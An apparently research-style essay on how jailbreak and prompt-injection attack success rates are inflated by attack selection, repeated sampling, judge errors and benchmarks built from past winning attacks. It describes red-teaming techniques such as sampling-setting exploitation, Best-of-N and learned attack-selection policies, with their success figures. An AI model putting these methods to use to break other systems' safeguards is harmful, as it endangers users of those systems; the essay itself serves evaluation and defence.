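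A further experiment makes it more likely that similarity between models itself helps attacks transfer. Angell and colleagues trained three source models to imitate the harmless replies of a target from another family. Each became more similar to its target, and attacks that were strong on the source then did better on the target. This held for both the fixed set of attacks and new ones optimised on the retrained models.

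Outside researchers usually can't inspect the internal representations of commercial models, but they may be able to judge how similar two models are from their replies. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), defences transferred better to a target model when they were developed on the model that behaved most like it than when they were developed on a random one. This result doesn't establish whether the same measure would predict how well selected attacks transfer.

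### Moving the search policy instead of the attacks

A team can also transfer what a search has learned, rather than the attacks it found. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to choose promising combinations from about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics. In each trial, the network scored 500 random combinations and passed the best to an attacking model, which wrote the attack. The network then learned from the results using a form of Thompson sampling.

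The researchers trained networks for 10,000 trials on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 70B, then used each one on the other model for 5,000 trials without retraining. They tried a cautious version that explored more and an aggressive version that concentrated on what had worked. The table gives the attack success rates, and the last column, calculated from them, shows how much of the improvement over random selection remained on the other model.

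| Target and version | Random selection | Network trained on the other model | Network trained on this target | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, cautious | 25.2% | 31.2% | 36.3% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B, aggressive | 25.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% | 96% |
| Llama 3 70B, cautious | 8.8% | 18.4% | 15.5% | 143% |
| Llama 3 70B, aggressive | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% | 46% |

The transferred networks beat random selection every time, so they had learned something that applied to both models. Zymet and colleagues report that the transferred networks achieved between 56% and 119% of the success rate of networks trained on the target itself, but those percentages include successes that random selection would have found anyway. The aggressive network trained on Mistral lost more than half of its advantage over random selection when used on Llama, while the one trained on Llama lost almost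 none of its advantage on Mistral.

The comparison also favours the transferred networks, because they had already finished training. The rates for networks trained on the target cover all 10,000 trials, including the early ones in which they had learned very little. This may be why the cautious network trained on Mistral appeared to do better on Llama than the one trained on Llama itself.

Llama Guard 2 judged success both during training and after the networks were moved to a new target. A network that had learned to exploit this judge's mistakes would have scored well on both targets and seemed good at attacking models in general. Zymet and colleagues used a different judge in another test, but there each network faced the model it had trained on, so that test doesn't show whether success on a new target depended on Llama Guard 2's mistakes.

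Success against two targets does not guarantee success against a third. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) found that how well learned attack policies transferred depended heavily on the model used in training, and that training on a mix of targets improved transfer.

### A weak transfer test

A small test can easily make transfer look better established than it is. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) describes a program that rewrites test prompts until a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, fails them. The prompts cover reasoning, following instructions and using tools, so many of the failures are ordinary mistakes rather than forbidden behaviour. Khandelwal then gave 15 prompts that the small model had failed to a larger one, Llama 3.3 70B.

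Based on a preliminary manual review, the paper reports that a "substantial fraction" of the 15 prompts worked, and suggests that the prompts exploit general patterns of behaviour rather than weaknesses of a small model. It gives no transfer rate. If ten of the 15 had worked, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%. Both models come from the Llama family, so even a high rate would not show how well the prompts work on models from other developers.

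The transfer test was also not independent of the search, because the larger model was the program's main writer of attacks and one of the three judges that confirmed the small model's failures. Khandelwal describes the transfer result as preliminary and leaves systematic review and further target models to future work.

Some of the prompts may also be hard for any model. Prompts with conflicting or ambiguous requirements transferred best. One, for example, asks for a summary of exactly three sentences along with a detailed explanation. A model can fail that prompt without sharing a weakness with the 8B model. Running the original, unrewritten prompts on the larger model would show how many it fails anyway.

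## What does an attack success rate measure once the attacks have been selected?

A clinical trial counts how many of its own patients survived, but doctors use the figure to estimate how future patients will fare. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an ASR works in the same way. It is an estimate of an underlying probability, and four choices determine which probability that is:

- the behaviours the attacker wants, and how common each one is
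- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access, knowledge and budget
- the criterion for success, which the judge is supposed to apply
- the way of combining attempts, for example whether one success in fifty tries counts as a success

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR measures its probability accurately. A trial that compared three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one would fail the first condition. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison still wouldn't show which treatment was better.

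When a team selects attacks by their results, the success rate for the winners doesn't represent everything the team tried. It is also less accurate than a rate for all the attacks, because the winners include attacks that were lucky and attacks that fooled the judge.

### 392 chances against one

Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation varies settings, such as temperature, that control how the model samples words. For each request, the researchers collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and a judge decided whether it was a success. For GCG, the researchers ran the search for 500 steps and took one reply to the final string.

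The 31% is a one-shot rate. The 89% is close to a best-of-K rate, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds, with K = 392. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Therefore:

best-of-K rate = 1 − (1 − p)^K

| One-shot rate | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
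| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

If every request were equally hard, a one-shot rate of just 0.56% would be enough to produce an 89% success rate in 392 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison in which GCG would also get 392 chances, using 392 of the 500 strings its search passes through. They also repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment, taking 49 replies to each request at each setting. The one-shot success rate was around 20% at most settings, lower than GCG's 31%, so GCG might have had the higher rate if each method had been given only one chance.

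The formula applies to one attack on one request, so it can't convert an average one-shot rate into an average best-of-K rate. Suppose a model always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never complies with the other 80. Its one-shot and best-of-49 rates are both 20%. A second model complies with each request one time in five. Its one-shot rate is also 20%, but its best-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

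Higher temperatures had a similar effect in the repeated experiment. They spread out the one-shot success rates without changing the average much. Fewer requests had a success rate near zero, so the best-of-49 rate rose. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the high success rates came from combining varied output with many attempts, not from the settings themselves.

### Plain repetition as a baseline

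Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 attack methods on eight models. They gave each method about 50 tries per request, but gave the baseline, the request without any attack, only one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries as well, on Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0. For 83% of the 160 requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In the original study, the best attack method reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%.

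The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Some of the 83% probably also comes from the choice of requests, because a model can answer harmless ones without failing a safety test. The original study found a success rate of 31% on this model with one reply per request and no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven, and clearly would not in two.

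Comparisons between kinds of harm have a related problem. A model may have a higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech only because the adult-content requests are milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. Comparing the two rates would make sense if each set of requests matched what users ask, because the rates would then reflect how often each kind of harm occurs.

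Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the 83% is a poor guide to how current models would do. But the arithmetic is the same for any model. If an attack gets 50 tries at each request, the plain request should get 50 tries too. Otherwise researchers will credit the attack with successes that repetition alone would have produced.

A best-of-K rate is still a reasonable measure if K is close to the number of tries a real attacker would have. Someone running an open model on their own computer can try thousands of times, while someone using a commercial service may lose their account after a few refusals. Their chances of success with the same attack differ, so a rate reported without K doesn't tell readers how likely either attacker is to succeed.

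### One set of results, several success rates

Even with a fixed number of attempts, a team can summarise its results in several ways. In an earlier example, attack X worked on requests 1 to 6, attack Y on requests 1 to 5, and attack Z on requests 7 to 10. Each of these figures could be called the ASR:

| What the team counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Successes out of all 30 pairings of attack and request | 50% |
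| Requests on which the best single attack works | 60% |
| Requests on which at least one attack works | 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published papers use the name "Top-1" for both of the last two quantities. Adding a fourth attack could raise either quantity but never lower it, so a bigger tournament will tend to produce higher rates for the same model. If the team picked X using the same ten requests, the 60% may also be too high because of the winner's curse.

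The 2025 Gray Swan competition shows how much the denominator can matter:

| What counts as a success | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A successful attempt | all attempts | about 3.4% |
| A successful interaction | user sessions | 12.7% on average |
| A behaviour that participants produced at least once | all 44 behaviours | 100% for every model |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* defines its main attack success rate (ASR) as successful interactions divided by user sessions for each model. If the overall ASR of 12.7% is all successes divided by all sessions, there were about 490,000 sessions, averaging between three and four attempts each. The overall figure also combines attacks typed into the chat, which had an ASR of 5.7%, with indirect prompt injections, which had an ASR of 27.1%. A competition with more indirect scenarios would have had a higher overall ASR even with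 the same models.

The 100% is a best-of-K rate with a very large K. The 1.8 million attempts average about 1,860 for each pairing of model and behaviour. With that many attempts, even attacks with a one-shot success rate of 0.5% would almost certainly succeed at least once. The 100% therefore shows that every model was vulnerable to every behaviour, but it can't show which models were harder to attack.

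When the organisers tested models with the 4,700 attacks in their benchmark, a single attack per behaviour produced violations for 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attacks per behaviour were enough to produce nearly every behaviour on most models. The single-attack rate is also a rate per attempt, so it can be compared with the 3.4% from the competition. Most of the increase probably comes from keeping only attacks that had already worked. An attacker could expect rates like these on a first attempt if they had the benchmark, but not if they were starting from scratch.

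Readers often can't tell which kind of rate a paper reports. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define their ASRs ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Recalculating an ASR requires detailed records of individual attempts. The existing records weren't good enough for the researchers' case study, so they had to run new experiments.

### When the judge is wrong

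A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it correctly counts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If α is the true success rate, then Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected one-shot ASR as:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one of their examples, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The error rates below, calculated from the figures they give, show how the models can still end up with different ASRs:

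| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes counted (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures wrongly counted (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

Model A looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies. The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) that had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge based on ChatGPT.

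A team can correct an ASR if it knows the judge's error rates. Rearranging the formula gives:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model B, this is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction based on the same two error rates, with a confidence interval for the result. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of replies, including some that the judge rejected. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target model and attack method, since an overall accuracy figure would hide the difference between models A and B.

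### Why false positives collect among the winners

Judge errors do more damage when a team keeps only the attacks judged successful. Suppose a team tries 10,000 attacks once each, and 2% of them succeed. The judge correctly labels 90% of the successes but also labels 2% of the failures as successes. The team therefore keeps 376 attacks, made up of 180 of the 200 real successes and 196 of the 9,800 failures. Only about 48% of the attacks it keeps really succeeded, although the judge labeled about 98% of all attempts correctly.

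The problem gets worse as the target becomes harder to attack. This table uses the same judge throughout:

| True success rate | Reported ASR | Share of winners that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.6% | 92% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 48% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 18% |
| 0.2% | 2.2% | 8% |

If a developer cut the true success rate tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%, the reported rate would fall by less than half, from 3.8% to 2.2%. Almost all the attacks in a library of winning attacks on the new model would be ones the judge had wrongly scored as successes.

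The correction in the previous section works for the whole pool of attempts but not for the winners. The winners are all attempts the judge passed, so their ASR is 100%, and the formula gives an impossible true rate of 111%. The team instead needs the judge's precision, the share of the attacks it passes that really succeeded. Precision depends on both the judge and how often the attacks really succeed, so a team can't take it from a test in which half the replies were harmful.

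Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never produces a certain behaviour, but the judge wrongly marks 2% of its replies as successful attacks. If these errors are independent, the judge will mark at least one of 50 replies as a success about 64% of the time. A study that counts any success in 50 tries would then report an ASR of about 64%, although no attack worked. In practice, a judge may make the same mistake repeatedly on some requests and never on others, which would make the figure lower.

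### What human checks have found

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of replies. One set contained 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of attack, excluding explicit refusals. Human labellers had marked 73 of the 330 as real successes. The table shows the best judge, JADES, alongside the judge from JailbreakBench. JADES divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each one, while the JailbreakBench judge gives a single overall verdict. The counts are calculated from Mu's percentages.

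| Judge | Accuracy | Replies passed | Passes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 77 | 10 (13%) |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 85 | 30 (35%) |

The JailbreakBench judge counted 30 failed attacks as successes and missed 18 real successes. These errors partly cancelled out, so the measured ASR was 26%, not far from the true 22%. An ASR can therefore be nearly right even when more than a third of the attacks counted as successes didn't work.

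JADES wrongly passed 3.9% of failures in this set and 5.8% in the other, which contained 400 replies from four older models and did include refusals. If its error rates on this set held in a pool where 2% of attacks succeed, only about a third of the attacks it passed would be real successes. The share would probably be higher in practice, because most failures in such a pool would be refusals, which are easier for a judge to recognise.

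Both sets are small, and all the target models are old. Each set also came from a team that developed one of the judges, and that team may have built the same idea of success into the set and the judge. However, JADES did best on both sets, including the one from a rival judge's developers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and focused on the attacks that appeared to succeed. One automated judge screened the replies, and people labelled 6,642 of those it passed. Four other judges then scored these replies. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four judges did only slightly better on average than a coin toss.

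One of those four, the HarmBench classifier, was right only 45% to 58% of the time on replies from two of the models when the researchers sent the requests unaltered. In Mu's tests, the same classifier agreed with people 88% of the time on the set that included refusals. Selection probably explains much of the difference, though the two studies also used different models, attacks and labelling instructions. The screening judge had already removed the replies that were easy to reject, so the other judges faced mostly difficult cases. Their near-chance accuracy therefore understates how well they judge replies in general, but it is relevant to a red team that keeps whatever a judge has passed.

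*A Coin Flip for Safety* contradicts itself on how many of the screening judge's passes were wrong. It reports 1,437 harmful replies, which would be 22% of the total, but also gives the share as 78%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also examined how judge errors affect the ranking of attack methods. Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the text, had the highest ASR in the comparison the paper highlights. Multiplying each method's ASR by the judge's precision moved Best-of-N to last place. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found that adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37 percentage points. It scored the replies with StrongREJECT, a judge designed to produce few false positives. But StrongREJECT was also the screening judge in *A Coin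 Flip for Safety*, so false positives may account for some of that gain.

Multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision can overcorrect when the judge has passed several replies to the same request, because one real success among them is enough. With a precision of 48% and independent errors, five passes would include at least one real success about 96% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several passes per behaviour instead of stopping at the first, though Best-of-N needed considerably more passes than the other methods for the same confidence.

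Adding more judges was less useful. For several behaviours, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a red team still needs human checks even when automated judges agree.

### When one example is enough

A red team might reply that it was looking for an example, not a rate. One leaked medical record is enough to show that an agent can leak such records, and Chouldechova and colleagues mainly criticize exercises that produce attack success rates for comparison.

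The example must be a real success, and selection makes this less certain. In the invented pool of 10,000 attacks, a winner picked at random is slightly more likely to be a judge's mistake than a real success. A person can check one attack easily by reading the reply, but checking thousands takes a lot of work. The behaviour must also be harmful enough to matter. One request in Chu and colleagues' set asked for a tip about using adult dating apps, and getting that tip wouldn't reveal a safety problem however many attacks the team had tried.

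One successful attack can't show that one model is safer than another, because a long enough search may find one for both. Finding no successful attack doesn't show that a model is safe either. If 300 independent attempts at a behaviour all fail, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with 392 attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time. The 1% limit applies only to attacks like the ones the team tried, and a more skilled attacker might do better.

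## Can a benchmark made of past winners compare models fairly?

Suppose models A, B and C are equally robust. Each fails on 100 of the 1,000 prompts in a pool, and the failures are independent, so any two models share about ten. A red team joins the list of prompts that broke A and the list that broke B into a benchmark of 200 items, then runs it on all three models.

| | Failures on A's list | Failures on B's list | Score |
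|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 55% |
| Model B | 10 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 55% |
| Model C | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 10% |

Model C looks more than five times as robust as the others only because the team never collected its failures. A bigger pool would make the percentages more precise, but the comparison would still be just as unfair.

The example assumes that every failure repeats. If A failed again on only half of its own list, it would score 30%. If it failed on only 10% of that list, the same as on B's, it would score 10% and the bias would be gone. In general:

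bias = share of items taken from the model's own failures × (rerun rate − success rate of the other items)

For model A in the table, half the items come from its own failures and the gap between the rates is 90 points, so the bias is 45 points. Target-specific fit adds to this bias, but lucky successes don't.

### The same problem in language tests

People who build tests of language understanding have met this bias too. When models began to score close to 100%, some researchers made the tests harder by keeping only the questions that an existing model, the adversary, found difficult. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied whether the choice of adversary affects which models look best. They took 18 models from the generation of BERT, an early Google language model, and used each in turn as the adversary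 on four sets of questions. Their filter works like this:

1. Train the adversary on a small part of the task, and use it to turn each question into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers to answer the questions from those numbers alone.
3. Drop every test question that most of the classifiers answer correctly.
4. Repeat with the remaining questions until a round removes very few.

Stronger adversaries left harder questions. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Most models answered 80–90% of the full dataset correctly, but none got more than 45% of the questions left by the strongest adversary. Guessing would get about 33%.

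The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. Some of this was probably noise, because on two of the sets the strongest adversaries left all the models so close together that a few questions could move a model several places. But noise should move models up as often as down, and models tested with an adversary from the same pretrained base nearly always fell, usually by several places, and never rose.

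Phang and colleagues trained the tested models separately from the copies they used for filtering, so they shared only the base model. The filter keeps questions that are hard to answer from the adversary's internal representation. Another model built on the same base presumably represents the questions similarly and does poorly on the same ones.

Questions written by people showed signs of the same effect. For the ANLI test, paid workers tried to write questions that a particular model would get wrong, and saw at once whether they had succeeded. In the two rounds aimed at the model RoBERTa-Large, most models did about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse. Only two of the models that people had written such questions to fool were among the 18 tested, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from these results.

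Red teaming is closer to ANLI than to the filter, because attackers, like ANLI's writers, work against a live model and get feedback. Their attacks may fit the source model more closely than filtered questions do, since a filter can only select from existing questions. The filter also favoured questions whose answers human annotators had disagreed on, much as red teams collect attacks that their judges scored wrongly.

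The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. The models were small by today's standards and trained for single tasks, and each filtered set had only one adversary. Gray Swan's benchmarks mix attacks from many source models, which reduces the bias. With 13 equally robust source models instead of two, the bias in the invented example would shrink from 45 points to about 7.

### A model's own attacks in the 2026 benchmark

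When Dziemian and colleagues reran the 2,679 attacks from the second Gray Swan competition, they kept each model's own attacks in its test for consistency. They also list how many attacks came from each source model, so the effect of this choice can be estimated. The table assumes that half of a model's own attacks worked again, roughly the lowest rate they report for these four models.

| Model | Own attacks | Reported score | Points from own attacks | Score without them |
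|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 2.5% | 0.8 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 | 45% | 6.4 | 44% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 315 | 51% | 5.9 | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 53% | 5.2 | 53% |

Opus 4.5 scores 2.5%, and about a third of that comes from the 1.6% of items that were selected against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 45% and gets many more points from attacks selected against it, but its score hardly changes without them because attacks selected against other models work on it almost as well. The bias is between 0.7 and 0.8 points for both models, which is trivial for Gemini 2.5 Pro but large for Opus 4.5, so the problem matters most when comparing the most robust models.

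The big differences in the benchmark remain after the correction. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not a source model, scored 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 attacks had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, its score without them would still be about 37%.

Correcting for this bias would probably strengthen one finding. Kimi K2 scored 30% when it reasoned before answering and 35% when it didn't, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that reasoning made it more robust. The benchmark included 211 attacks from the reasoning version and none from the other, so the bias probably made the reasoning version look less robust than it was.

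Comparisons between models with similar scores are less reliable. The benchmark includes 163 attacks that originally succeeded against GPT-5 and 109 that originally succeeded against GPT-5.1. If half of each set works again when rerun on the same model, these attacks add 3.0 points to GPT-5's score and 2.0 points to GPT-5.1's. The GPT-5.1 set is probably smaller partly because participants could attack that model only in the final wave of the competition. A one-point gap between the two models could therefore reflect the competition's schedule.

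The benchmark from the 2025 competition spreads the bias more evenly. About 4.5% of the attacks came from each of its 22 source models, so a model's own attacks could add at most about 4.5 points to its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini benefited most, since none of the attacks came from them.

### Leaving a model's own attacks out

The obvious correction is to score each model only on attacks sampled from other models. In the invented example, A would then be tested only on B's list, B only on A's, and C on both, and all three would score 10%. When scoring A, the team must drop only A's list, not every prompt known to have broken A. About ten prompts broke both A and B, and removing those from B's list as well would give A a score of zero.

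Opus 4.5's 44 attacks transferred especially well, so dropping them for that model alone would exempt it from some of the strongest attacks in the set while every other model was still tested on them. The corrected 1.7% is therefore a fair estimate of how Opus 4.5 handles other models' attacks, but it isn't strictly comparable with the other scores.

A fairer way to compare two models is to drop the attacks that came from either one and score both on the rest. For Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that leaves 2,291 attacks. This method can't rank all 13 source models on one common set, because dropping the attacks that came from them would leave none. Under this method, only models outside the 13, such as Gemini 3 Pro, can be scored on the full set.

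Because participants carried attacks between models, the benchmark may list some of a model's own attacks under other models. Related models can also share weaknesses, as they did in the language tests. A stricter version of the correction would drop all 337 attacks listed under the three Claude models, along with near-copies, when scoring any of those models.

Phang and colleagues suggest combining several different adversaries, and recommend against measuring a test's difficulty with the model used to make it. Anthropic followed a similar principle when it reported results on the newer set of 1,130 attacks in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July 2026. It gave results for several companies' models but warned that those for Gemini 3.1 Pro are "not directly comparable", because participants had attacked that model in the competition that supplied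 the set.

The warning covers only part of the selection, though. Anthropic says it chose attacks with "high transferability across target models", but doesn't list those targets. If they included older versions of some of the tested models, the attacks may work better against those model families than against others.

### How an attack set ages

Attacks found against a model make that model look worse than it is. They can also make its successors look better than they are, because the organisers shared the attacks with the model's developer. Based on the counts for each source model, Anthropic would hold about 48% of the benchmark's attacks, OpenAI about 46% and Amazon about 58%. These shares include the attacks on the four open models, because every partner company received those attacks.

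If a successor learned to block only the shared attacks, and these were as effective as the withheld ones, its score would fall by about half even if it resisted new attacks no better than before. For a successor to Opus 4.5, blocking just the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 would cut the score from 2.5% to 1.7%.

Comparing an old model with its successor therefore exaggerates progress, because the old model faces attacks selected for beating it and the new one may have trained on them. Comparisons between companies are also skewed, because a company outside the partnership would have received none of the private attacks.

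The organisers know which attacks each company received, so they could check for this by comparing how far a successor's score falls on those attacks and on the withheld ones. A much bigger fall on the shared attacks would suggest that the model had learned those attacks specifically.

Two groups that built benchmarks from winning attacks try to keep them fair by withholding most of the attacks and running new competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes plans for a private, regularly updated leaderboard to prevent overfitting to known attacks. Dziemian and colleagues published their scenarios and testing software but only a small share of the attacks, and they offer to run the full benchmark on request. They plan to write new scenarios for each competition and use the latest models.

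Keeping the attacks private slows leakage but doesn't stop it. Partner companies already have their share of the attacks, and a developer can invent new attacks for the public scenarios and train on those. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the attacks to its developer's servers. Privacy has another drawback, which is that fewer people can read the attacks and replies and catch the judges' mistakes.

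New competitions solve the problem of old attacks but make scores harder to compare over time. If the average score falls from one round to the next, the models may have improved, the scenarios may be harder to exploit, or some of the best attackers may have stayed away. Running a few unchanged older models in every round would help distinguish these explanations. Each new round also creates new source models, which is why Gemini 3.1 Pro needed its warning.

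A fixed set can also become too easy, as the 2025 benchmark did for Claude models. Anthropic still used it for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 but had dropped it by July. Near-perfect scores can mean that the models have become more robust in general, have learned these particular attacks, or both, and we can't tell which from the benchmark alone.

### What developers report

Developers disclose very different amounts about their prompt-injection testing. VentureBeat compared the safety documents four companies had published by spring 2026. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported prompt-injection tests in four settings, some with results for repeated attempts. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a single score on known attacks in one setting, the connectors that link the model to outside services. Google had published no prompt-injection test for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used AgentDojo, a public set of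 97 tasks.

A single score on known attacks is weak evidence of how well a model resists an attacker who keeps trying. VentureBeat also reports that the testing company Promptfoo got past GPT-5.2's safeguards in 4.3% of baseline tests but 78.5% of multi-turn ones, and that OpenAI's system card contained no comparable figures.

The same model's scores also vary widely between sets. Opus 4.5 scored 2.5% on the benchmark from the second competition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on another Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

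Anthropic reports results on fixed attacks alongside tests it calls adaptive, in which attackers refine their attacks by interacting with a model. It also did this in its February card for Opus 4.6. The Opus 5 card gives results for four models, shown here with reasoning turned on and no added safeguards. The first column of figures is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and the others are success rates per attempt.

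| Model | Fixed set, 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the fixed set, but in the browser, attacks by professional red-teamers succeeded against Mythos 5 about 30 times as often as against Sonnet 5. In Mythos 5's own card, published in June, Anthropic had reported the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. Anyone who relied on that result to predict the model's behaviour in a browser would have been badly misled. The reversal shows that a good score on one set may not carry over to another kind of task. It doesn't prove that fixed attacks caused the difference, because the settings differ in more than how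 the attackers worked.

The fixed set is more useful for detecting large gaps between models that weren't sources. Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, failed within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 20.0% of the time. Added safeguards can't explain the Claude models' lead, because Anthropic ran its own models without them, while the others may have had some. But small gaps are unreliable with only 28 scenarios. If the score is an average over scenarios, a single scenario in which attackers succeed about half the time could produce Opus 5's 2.0%. Its lead over Mythos 5 could then depend on one or two scenarios.

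The coding test is also less adaptive than it may seem. Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, optimised its attacks on an earlier set of models, in the same 40 scenarios that Anthropic then used to test its latest models, with 200 attempts per scenario. The result for a new model therefore partly measures how well attacks transfer from older models. If Opus 4.8 was among the earlier models, attacks fitted to it inflated its 7.03% attack success rate, and the drop to 0.56% for Opus 5 overstates the improvement. But much of the improvement is probably real, because the success rate fell by a similar factor in the computer-use test, where Shade optimised its attacks directly on the test cases.

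Very low scores are easy to overinterpret. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic got that result with its strongest safeguards switched on, and Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also scored zero with them. The test therefore can't rank the three protected systems. It also can't rule out rare failures, even with ten attempts per scenario. If the scenarios are a representative sample, similar attacks could still succeed in up to about 2% of scenarios, at 95% confidence.

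In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on the newer Gray Swan benchmark. Because the attacks are older than the model, the result is better evidence of how Mythos 5.1 handles known attacks than of how it would handle attackers who set out to break it.

OpenAI has since published more detailed results, and they disagree with the fixed set about which of its models is safest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes an August update to the GPT-5.6 system card. OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, succeeded with about 0.05% of its direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks did better:

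| Model | OpenAI's indirect attacks, average success | Gray Swan's fixed set, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Of the three models, Sol has the worst result in OpenAI's tests and the best on Gray Swan's set. The differences in OpenAI's tests are small and may be due to chance, but Sol's large advantage over Luna on Gray Swan's set does not appear there. OpenAI's attacks may work unusually well against Sol, or Gray Swan's may work unusually well against Luna. Running both sets of attacks on all three models in the same scenarios would help to show which explanation is right.

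## How should attacks be selected for a claim about one system, and for a claim about many?

A bank about to launch an assistant built on model A wants to know how criminals could break that assistant, so it should keep attacks that are closely fitted to model A. A researcher who argues that language models share a weakness needs attacks that work on models not used in the search, and should make sure the results don't depend on a close fit to one model.

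Red teams use selected attacks to support four main claims, and the right way to select depends on the claim:

| Claim | Target-specific fit | What to keep out of the search |
|---|---|---|
| This system can fail | Helps | Only a fresh attempt to confirm the result |
| This system fails at most so often under a given effort | Helps, if real attackers could tune too | The attempts and behaviours behind the published rate |
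| Model A is more robust than model B | Harms, unless the team tunes equally hard on both | Both models and their relatives, or else the scored behaviours |
| This weakness is common to many models | Harms | Prompts, behaviours, judges and whole model families |

### This system can fail

One real success is enough to show that a particular system is vulnerable, so the team can search for attacks on that system as hard as it likes. An attack that works only because of a quirk in the system still counts, since the quirk is part of the system. The attack then needs to succeed again in one fresh attempt, and a person needs to confirm the result.

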